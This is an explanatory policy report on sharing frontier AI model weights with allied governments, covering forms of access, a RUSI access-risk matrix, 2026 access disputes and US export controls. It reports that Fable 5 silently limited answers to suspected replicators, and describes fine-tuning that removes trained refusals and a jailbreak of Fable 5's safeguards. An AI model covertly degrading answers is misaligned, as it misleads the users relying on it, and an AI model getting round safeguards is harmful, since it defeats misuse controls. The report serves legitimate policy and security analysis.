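# Sharing frontier AI model weights with allied governments: security, oversight and control

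## What model weights are and what an ally could be given

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It writes and analyses software, answers questions at an expert level and works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models. Customers usually pay to use them over the internet, while the models stay in data centres under the company's control.

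Some governments allied to the United States want firmer access than that. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com summary of Politico reporting, says that European Union institutions have openly demanded access to the American models that are best at finding security flaws. At first, only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate those models.

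An allied government could receive anything from a list of a model's answers to the model itself. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run it. Suppose the cyber agency of a mid-sized ally asks an American company for a model that finds software flaws, so that it can search the code behind the country's tax system and power grid before an attacker does. The company and the US government then have to decide how much of the model to share, and on what terms.

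### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made up of layers of simple processing units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than engineers writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections. When the model makes a mistake on an example, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned.

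Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. Software splits the user's text into short fragments called tokens, converts them to numbers, passes these through the model's layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights stay the same throughout, so a copy run elsewhere has the same abilities as the original.

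Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It is further training, on a much smaller scale, that adapts a model to a task such as reading radiological images or, for the cyber agency, analysing an old programming language that the tax system still uses. Whoever does the fine-tuning needs the weights, but some developers sell it as a service, so a customer can have a model adapted without receiving the file.

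The same technique can remove safeguards, the measures that developers add to prevent misuse. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the service around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Whoever receives the bare weights gets only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can undo. This is the main reason Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from a model with downloadable weights than from one that users reach only through the developer's service.

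### A cheap copy of an expensive thing

Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A copy of the weights may be worth even more, because developers also spend heavily on finding methods that work before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of the research computing budget.

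Spending has risen steeply since. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, a wider category than training, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A frontier model's weights can fit on one drive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their largest models, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, so the estimate here uses a model whose size is public. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, but Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte. Lambda, a cloud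 company that serves the model, gives the total as about 1.56 terabytes. A connection running at a full ten gigabits per second would transfer that in about 21 minutes.

Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, since the weights have to sit in the fast memory of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Kimi K3 does not use all of its weights at once. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion parameters as active for any one token. The next token may call on different ones, however, so the whole set normally has to stay loaded. How many accelerators this takes depends on the chip and on the number of users:

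- The team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, found that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in a single server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. On the B200 generation it needs at least 16 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).
- The configurations that NVIDIA documents use between 16 and 48.
- Moonshot itself, on its Kimi website, recommends 64 or more for efficient service.

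A government agency would therefore need dozens of accelerators at most sites, though a single server might be enough for a small team. Many states could afford that. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the cost of domestic infrastructure for running models on sensitive government work at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They consider frontier training out of reach for states that start with little capability of their own. The main thing such a state lacks to run a frontier model is therefore the weights file.

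The weights do not include the training data or the code and know-how used in the training run. An ally that received them could therefore use and adapt the model but could not build its successor.

### Four forms of access

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of public release, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download and modify. An arrangement with a single government needs different categories, because the government can hold a copy that the public does not have, and can hold it in a form that it is not meant to read. Four forms cover most of what a developer could offer the cyber agency. They differ in who has the weights, who sees the queries (the questions, documents and code that go into the model) and who can stop the model from running.

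Under output-only sharing, the developer runs the model and gives the ally only the results, such as a list of flaws in the tax system's software with a suggested repair for each. The developer keeps the weights, sees every query because its own staff enter them, and can stop sharing at any time. If the software is not public, the ally must first give the developer the source code.

Hosted access lets the agency's analysts send queries to a model running on machines controlled by the developer or its cloud provider. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025, and developers offered 45 of them through this kind of interface. The developer or its cloud provider holds the weights and, unless the agency has arranged otherwise with them, can ordinarily see the queries. The developer can end the service by closing the account, and may be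 obliged to do so. In June 2026, a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere.

A sealed copy is a set of encrypted weights kept on the ally's premises. Approved hardware can decrypt and run them, but the ally is not meant to be able to read or copy them. The agency using the model keeps its queries inside its own building, while whoever controls the decryption keys can stop the model by withholding them. This arrangement depends on the hardware resisting tampering by an owner with private physical access and unlimited time.

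Full transfer gives the ally readable weights that it can run, alter and copy as it sees fit. Only the ally sees the queries, and only it can stop the model. The developer can ask the ally to return or delete its copy but has no technical means of enforcing either request, and it cannot make the ally install a corrected version. The developer is in a similar position to one that has published its weights on the internet, with the large difference that the recipient is a single government with secrecy laws and a reason to protect the file. That government becomes a custodian, meaning an organisation that holds a copy of the weights, as would any ministry, contractor or military partner to which it passed a further copy.

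### Three parties and what they want

Any such arrangement involves at least three parties, and a bargain that suits two of them can fail because of the third.

The developer, the company that trained the model, wants to earn money from a model that cost billions and that a rival could copy in under an hour. It also does not want the model used in cyberattacks. It has reason to serve foreign customers, who supply a growing share of the American laboratories' revenue, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But it owes its duties to shareholders, creditors and its home government, so an ally can rely on its promise of uninterrupted service only as far as those duties allow.

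The producing state is the government with legal authority over the developer. It wants to keep the most capable models away from hostile states and criminals. It also wants its allies to be able to defend their own networks, since an attacker who gets into an ally's systems may find a way into shared ones. These aims conflict when it decides whether to let a copy of a model leave the country. Controlling access also gives it influence. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership on AI.

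Finally, the ally wants access that will continue in a crisis. After the June 2026 directive, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The ally also wants to keep its queries private. This matters to the cyber agency because a record of the unrepaired flaws in a national power grid would show an attacker how to exploit them. The ally may also want to adapt the model to its own systems and languages.

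A producing state will regard the power to stop a shared model as a safeguard against theft or misuse, while an ally will regard it as a weakness in its defences. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the ally's distrust well but is less useful as a forecast. Europe could build Galileo with enough money and known engineering, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the two producers on a credible path to independent frontier models.

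### Why governments are asking now

Very few countries have frontier model weights to share. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from them. Stanford HAI's broader count of notable models from 2025 is slightly less lopsided, with 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. That list is hand-picked and includes models noted for their historical importance or citations, so it is a weaker guide to who holds the frontier. Companies produced more than 90% of the models on it, so an allied government has to deal with a foreign firm as well as a foreign state.

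AI models have become useful to both attackers and defenders in cyber conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. On the defensive side, an AI agent built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, in July 2025, early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. Anthropic later reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, which is why the cyber agency's request is both reasonable and hard to grant.

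The agency could download an open model without asking anyone, and the capability it would lose by doing so can be roughly measured. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3, an open model, with the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. When tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser engine, the best closed models managed to run code of their own choosing in about twenty cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

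The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. The comparison also covers only the middle of 2026, and the gap had been narrowing. But the gap was wide on the very task the agency has in mind, and an attacker who gained access to a closed model, by stealing an account or getting around a safeguard, would be using the more capable kind of model.

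Even the best model would not make up for neglecting basic security. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. An agency can fix these weaknesses without anyone's permission, but it has to find them first, which is slow work for people in old government code.

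## Choosing between outputs, hosted access and weights

The cyber agency is responsible for securing the tax system's software, which the government wrote. It also inspects the power grid's control software, most of which comes from foreign vendors, and defends a classified network at the defence ministry. It wants a model that can find flaws in all three and help repair them, and it wants to test whether the model is dangerous before its analysts rely on it. It would also like to train the model on the tax system's old programming language. It wants all of this to keep working in a crisis, including one that begins with a dispute with Washington.

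The developer and the producing state can answer each part of the request separately. A sensible starting point is the least access that will do the job, a rule security engineers call least privilege. The developer can easily add access later, but nobody can take back a readable copy of the weights.

### The least access that meets each need

Output-only sharing is enough for a one-off search for software flaws. It works especially well for software that many countries use, because they can all use the results of one search. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. By early June 2026, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

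Repairing flaws takes more access to the model, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. An analyst who receives a report must check that the flaw exists on their particular system, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Each step raises new questions for the model. Under output-only sharing, the analyst must send every question to the developer's staff and wait for an answer, while hosted access lets the analyst ask the model directly. Many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches and to check new software before release.

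However, the agency would need more than an ordinary hosted account. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they also deliberately block ambiguous requests, including searches for security vulnerabilities, and pass them to an older model. Because such searches are the agency's main task, it would need Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic reserves for trusted defenders, or another developer's equivalent, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber.

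Testing a model for danger also calls for hosted access. If the developer shared only outputs, it would choose the questions, and the agency would be reading the developer's own account of its product.

Hosted access is unsuitable for classified data, because every query sends secrets outside the ally's control. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer might waive that requirement for a government, or run the model in a data centre that the ally has approved, and this could be enough for less sensitive secrets. But if the defence ministry's network has no connection to the internet, the ministry needs a sealed copy of the model on that network. It can keep its queries private without being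 able to read the weights, so full transfer would add risk without improving privacy.

The agency needs at least a hosted fine-tuning service to adapt the model to the old programming language, because a list of results gives it nothing to fine-tune. If the training examples are classified, the agency needs a sealed copy that allows training inside it, or readable weights if no such copy is available.

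The access needed for continuity depends on the crisis. If sabotage cuts the undersea cables, a hosted account fails, but a sealed copy keeps running as long as its lease (its time-limited permission to run) lasts until the cables are repaired. If the producing state withdraws permission, the sealed copy stops when the lease lapses. Access after that point is the only item on the agency's list that nothing short of full transfer can fully meet. An open model such as Kimi K3, installed on the agency's own machines, is a cheap partial substitute. It would do the work less well, but no foreign government could switch it off. The flaw reports that the agency has already received also remain useful after a cut-off.

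### What testers miss when they can only ask questions

The agency might argue that it cannot test a model properly without seeing inside it, and research on outside testing supports this up to a point. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers question the model and see its answers. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation, the probabilities the model assigns to each token and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the calculations inside the model as it runs.

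Black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and they choose those inputs based on their own assumptions, so they may miss a dangerous ability they didn't think to look for. Hurel and colleagues also cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that testers who see only inputs and outputs can mistake the cause of what they observe. For example, if a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it, and testers may not be able to tell which. Anyone deciding whether to send weights abroad needs to know, because the filter would not be sent with them.

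Testers can still learn a great deal without reading the weights. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos Preview exercises that required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden marker. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed both simulations in May, the first in six of ten attempts and the second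 in three.

The institute's main reservation was that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The testers would need a harder target to find out, and deeper access to the model would not help.

An ally can also do white-box testing without holding a copy of the weights. Its testers can examine them on the developer's premises, in a computing environment that lets nothing out, and Hurel and colleagues recommend such environments as one control. Demand for these visits will probably grow. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Hurel written after the June export order, argues that outside testers will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. It also points to a legal route for Europeans, since the AI Act empowers the EU's AI Office to demand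 information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues set eight kinds of access against eight kinds of risk and rate each combination. They rate a risk high where the access is a primary means of attack, medium where it makes an attack notably easier, and low where it contributes only indirectly. The ratings draw on published research, known incidents and workshops held in late 2025; 39 experts contributed to the project as a whole. Google, itself a developer, supported the work. Four of the eight rows matter most to an ally:

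| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
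| Access to the servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are for outside testers, but much of the reasoning also applies to governments because it concerns what each kind of access makes possible. Once testers can read the weights, the rated risk of theft rises from medium to high, and the rated risk of accidental exposure rises from low to high. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in February 2023. Its full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

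Hosted access also has risks. The risk of theft is rated medium even when users can only ask the model questions, since a patient user can partly copy a model through its answers. Whoever steals an analyst's login to Mythos 5 gets a capable hacking tool with fewer safeguards than the public version. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers use hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically, with a check for dormant accounts. These measures would suit the cyber agency just as well.

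Fine-tuning belongs in the row of the matrix that Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest overall. An ally's fine-tuning can weaken the model's trained refusals even through a hosted service. A developer should therefore treat a request to adapt a model as a larger request than one to use it, and should retest the model after any fine-tuning. The matrix has no row for a sealed copy. The nearest match is access to the servers, although an ally with a sealed copy owns them. Hurel and colleagues note that server access is the hardest to detect and revoke.

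Other parts of the study fit allied governments poorly. Hurel and colleagues exclude government regulators and law enforcement, and they assume a tester who signs a contract, does a defined job and leaves. An agency would want access for years, and a developer would find a sovereign state much harder to sue. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that developers and testers log and review sessions, which would expose the queries an ally wants to protect. The matrix covers only dangers that arise from the tester's access, so an ally would have to add columns for loss of service and exposure of its queries.

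The three levels of access may be more useful to governments than the ratings. RUSI objects that labels such as "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political and do not specify what the holder may do. If an agency asks for grey-box access to a named model for 60 days, a developer can price the request and a licensing official can assess it.

### What allies received in 2026

Allied governments and companies gained a good deal of access in 2026, but none of the announcements mentions an ally receiving weights, sealed or readable.

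In April, the month of the British tests of Mythos Preview, OpenAI approached the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported on 22 April that the company was starting to brief members that week so that they could pass its vetting and sign up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Government applicants faced the same checks as commercial customers. Reuters' *OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports* (2026) relayed the story but could not verify it, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

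On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and companies whose code governments rely on. All had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an allied cyber agency is among them.

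The White House published an executive order the same day. It invites developers to give the US government a 30-day preview of their most capable models before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June it received the order to suspend both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models that were already available, and these identified the same flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the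 launch, but the order made no exception for allies.

The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June that EU officials had taken the matter up with the White House because Anthropic could not restore their access on its own. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 that month, amid a separate dispute over Anthropic's status as a supply-chain risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The US government then gave American organisations priority, approving Mythos 5 on 26 June for a first group of more than 100, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, though Anthropic was still working with it that day to extend Mythos 5 to international partners. Fortune (2026) reported the return of global access and the US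 commerce secretary's confirmation. A note dated 1 July reports that access to both models is back but does not specify for whom.

A week later, on 7 and 8 July, NATO leaders met in Ankara. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, a summary of Politico's reporting, describes allies as frustrated by the previous month's reversals. The White House had also restricted OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American firms. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former leader of NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects where they lack consensus.

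American control tightened after the summit. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the White House wanted American officials to review the two companies' new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This change affected the ally with perhaps the best record of testing these models, and testing is among the most modest things an ally can ask for.

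### The best case for each form

Output-only sharing gives an attacker the least to work with, since the ally has no login to steal and no file to copy. However, the ally must wait for results and trust the sender. It cannot tell from a list of flaws what the sender has left out, and the sender may have reasons for omitting something. According to The Next Web's summary, American agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. If American intelligence were using a flaw in a common router, an American developer might come under pressure not to mention it. The ally could plant a few known flaws in the code it submits and check whether the sender reports them. This would expose careless work but not a deliberate omission.

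Hosting lets the developer act on what it learns. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had it in place when Fable 5 returned to users. If allies had held their own copies, each would have had to agree to install it. The developer can also spot a hijacked account and close it within minutes. The ally needs no accelerators of its own and can move to each new model as it appears. Between April and May, Mythos Preview went from three successes to six on the simulated company network. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a copy delivered in April may have been out of date by the middle of May.

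The ally also has to accept the service as the provider runs it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* recounts that Anthropic apologised on 11 June because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate the technology. An agency might take months to notice that its results had quietly got worse. Contracts can help a little. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. But Anthropic complied with the June order on the day it arrived, and the cut-off lasted 18 days, which is less time than most lawsuits take.

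The argument for sharing weights starts from the same episode, in which allied users lost access to two models because researchers at one American company had found a weakness in another's safeguards. The allies could not have prevented this. A government can reasonably refuse to let the defence of its power grid depend on access that can be lost this way. Running a copy on its own premises also keeps the list of the grid's unrepaired flaws in the country. Producing states also have a reason to consider sharing weights. RUSI argues that heavy-handed restrictions drive other countries towards national models and Chinese open ones, and it notes that a group of British firms, including BAE Systems, has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

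Most of this argument supports giving an ally a sealed copy, which is enough to protect privacy and keep the model available during a short interruption. Full transfer would also make the ally independent of the producing state, which is the benefit that state has the least reason to grant.

The agency would therefore do best to split its request. It can apply now for a restricted hosted account to use on the tax system and any grid software its vendors let it submit. For products that many countries share, it can accept output-only reports. While it waits for vetting, it can install an open model as a fallback and practise with it. It should request a sealed copy only for the classified network, where hosted access won't work and where it can best justify the cost and the risk to the other two parties.

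## Getting legal permission to share a model abroad

The agency's split request to an American developer covers reports on products that many countries share, a restricted hosted account, and a sealed copy for the classified network. Before agreeing to any of it, the developer has to check the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

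The export rules a developer faces depend heavily on the date. BIS published a detailed control on model weights in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the control, and deleted it in November 2026. In between, the Commerce Department used a single letter to cut off every foreign user of two models. The developer therefore needs to know which restrictions already exist and how fast the government can add one.

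### How export control works

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a number and one or more reasons for control. Those reasons and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An item with no entry on the list may still need a licence, because Part 744 of the regulations restricts certain uses and users whatever the item is.

The exporter also has to decide whether the transaction counts as an export. Sending model weights to a server abroad clearly does. If the ally then sends the weights to a third country, that is a reexport, and if it gives them to another organisation within its own country, that is an in-country transfer. American rules can require a licence for both, so they can still apply after the weights are delivered.

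If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a control on weights would cover employees who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. For example, if a French researcher on a work visa in San Francisco opened a controlled weights file, this would count as an export to France. Similarly, if the ally's agency gives an employee from a third country access to the weights, this is a deemed reexport to that employee's country.

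Remote use of a hosted model is harder to classify because only queries and answers cross the border. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to remote access to controlled technology. The vote suggests that House members did not think existing law already covered such access.

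An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Licences generally last four years. Licence exceptions in the regulations let an exporter go ahead without applying if it meets set conditions.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the usual public notice and comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that NVIDIA received one in 2025.

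### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January, in the last days of the Biden administration. It mostly concerned chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counted towards this total, but collecting training data did not.

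BIS wanted to control capability and used training computation as a stand-in for it, since models trained with more computation tend to perform better. It accepted that better measures might emerge. It exempted open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would bother to divert its weights when better ones were free to download.

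Under the second exemption, the control would have covered fewer models each time someone published a stronger open model. BIS planned to compare models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, so a closed model that was ordinary overall but unusually good at hacking might have escaped the control. The tool the cyber agency wants could be such a model.

For models still above the threshold, the rule required a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 close partners and denial for everyone else. The partners were the other four members of the Five Eyes, three in East Asia (Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and 11 in Europe (Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Spain). BIS justified these strict terms by arguing that weights are easy to copy, so one diversion could give an adversary permanent access to a model.

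A mid-sized ally could easily have been left off the list, which excluded 19 of the 31 other NATO members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states.

The partners could also avoid applying for a licence if they met the conditions for weights in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed country. The recipient could keep the weights there or in most other places, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An allied government agency could probably have used this exception, because it applied to "entities" in general, whereas BIS expressly limited another exception in the same rule, for chip manufacturing, to the private sector.

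In return, the facility that stored the weights had to meet three sets of security requirements:

- **The data centre.** It had to meet a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding baseline for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The rooms at the core of the site could have no windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.
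- **The weights.** They had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out how much data each connection legitimately needed to send, then monitor and cap it. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, it could offer access only through a narrow, well-tested interface.
- **The staff.** Anyone entering without an escort needed vetting. The operator had to turn away people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

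Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so sending them in six months requires roughly 100 kilobytes per second. At about four bytes per token, fifty analysts each receiving a hundred tokens per second would use only a fifth of that. A small agency could therefore do its ordinary work over a connection too slow to trigger the stricter requirement under the six-month test, though a link used for backups would far exceed the threshold.

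BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. The control also covered fine-tuned versions, so an ally could not have avoided it by adapting its copy.

The rule added no restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces, because BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also exempted deemed exports to employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, so American laboratories could keep their foreign researchers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted both foreign customers and foreign researchers.

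### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect until the department finished repealing it. This differs from Rozenshtein's account, in which President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

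BIS had made one attempt by then, sending a final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrawing it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The licence exception for weights was still in the published regulations in August. The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

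For eighteen months, a developer that sent covered weights to an unlisted ally without a licence would have broken a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The promise gave developers little protection, because the government could withdraw it after a developer had shared a readable copy of a model that it could not take back.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind it.

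The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. Anthropic would have had to shut out an Indian student in Boston while still serving an American tourist in Delhi, and it had no quick way to tell them apart. Before the controls ended, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, apparently to comply with the order more selectively. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers and their customers to consider whether they also need to check users' nationality.

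The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on the export regulations, which would make this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the measure, which the department later dropped, as a licence requirement. An "is informed" letter would fit that description and the speed of events.

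The government and Anthropic give different accounts of the jailbreak that prompted the letter, a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented the government's case. He said that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety.

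Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and could have got similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The disagreement may be partly about whether Fable 5 helped attackers find flaws or exploit them. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models identified the same flaws, which is good evidence that Fable 5 added little to an attacker's ability to find them. But Sacks's phrase suggests a working attack, and turning a flaw into one is a separate and often harder task. The tests Anthropic described do not establish whether Fable 5 made that task easier.

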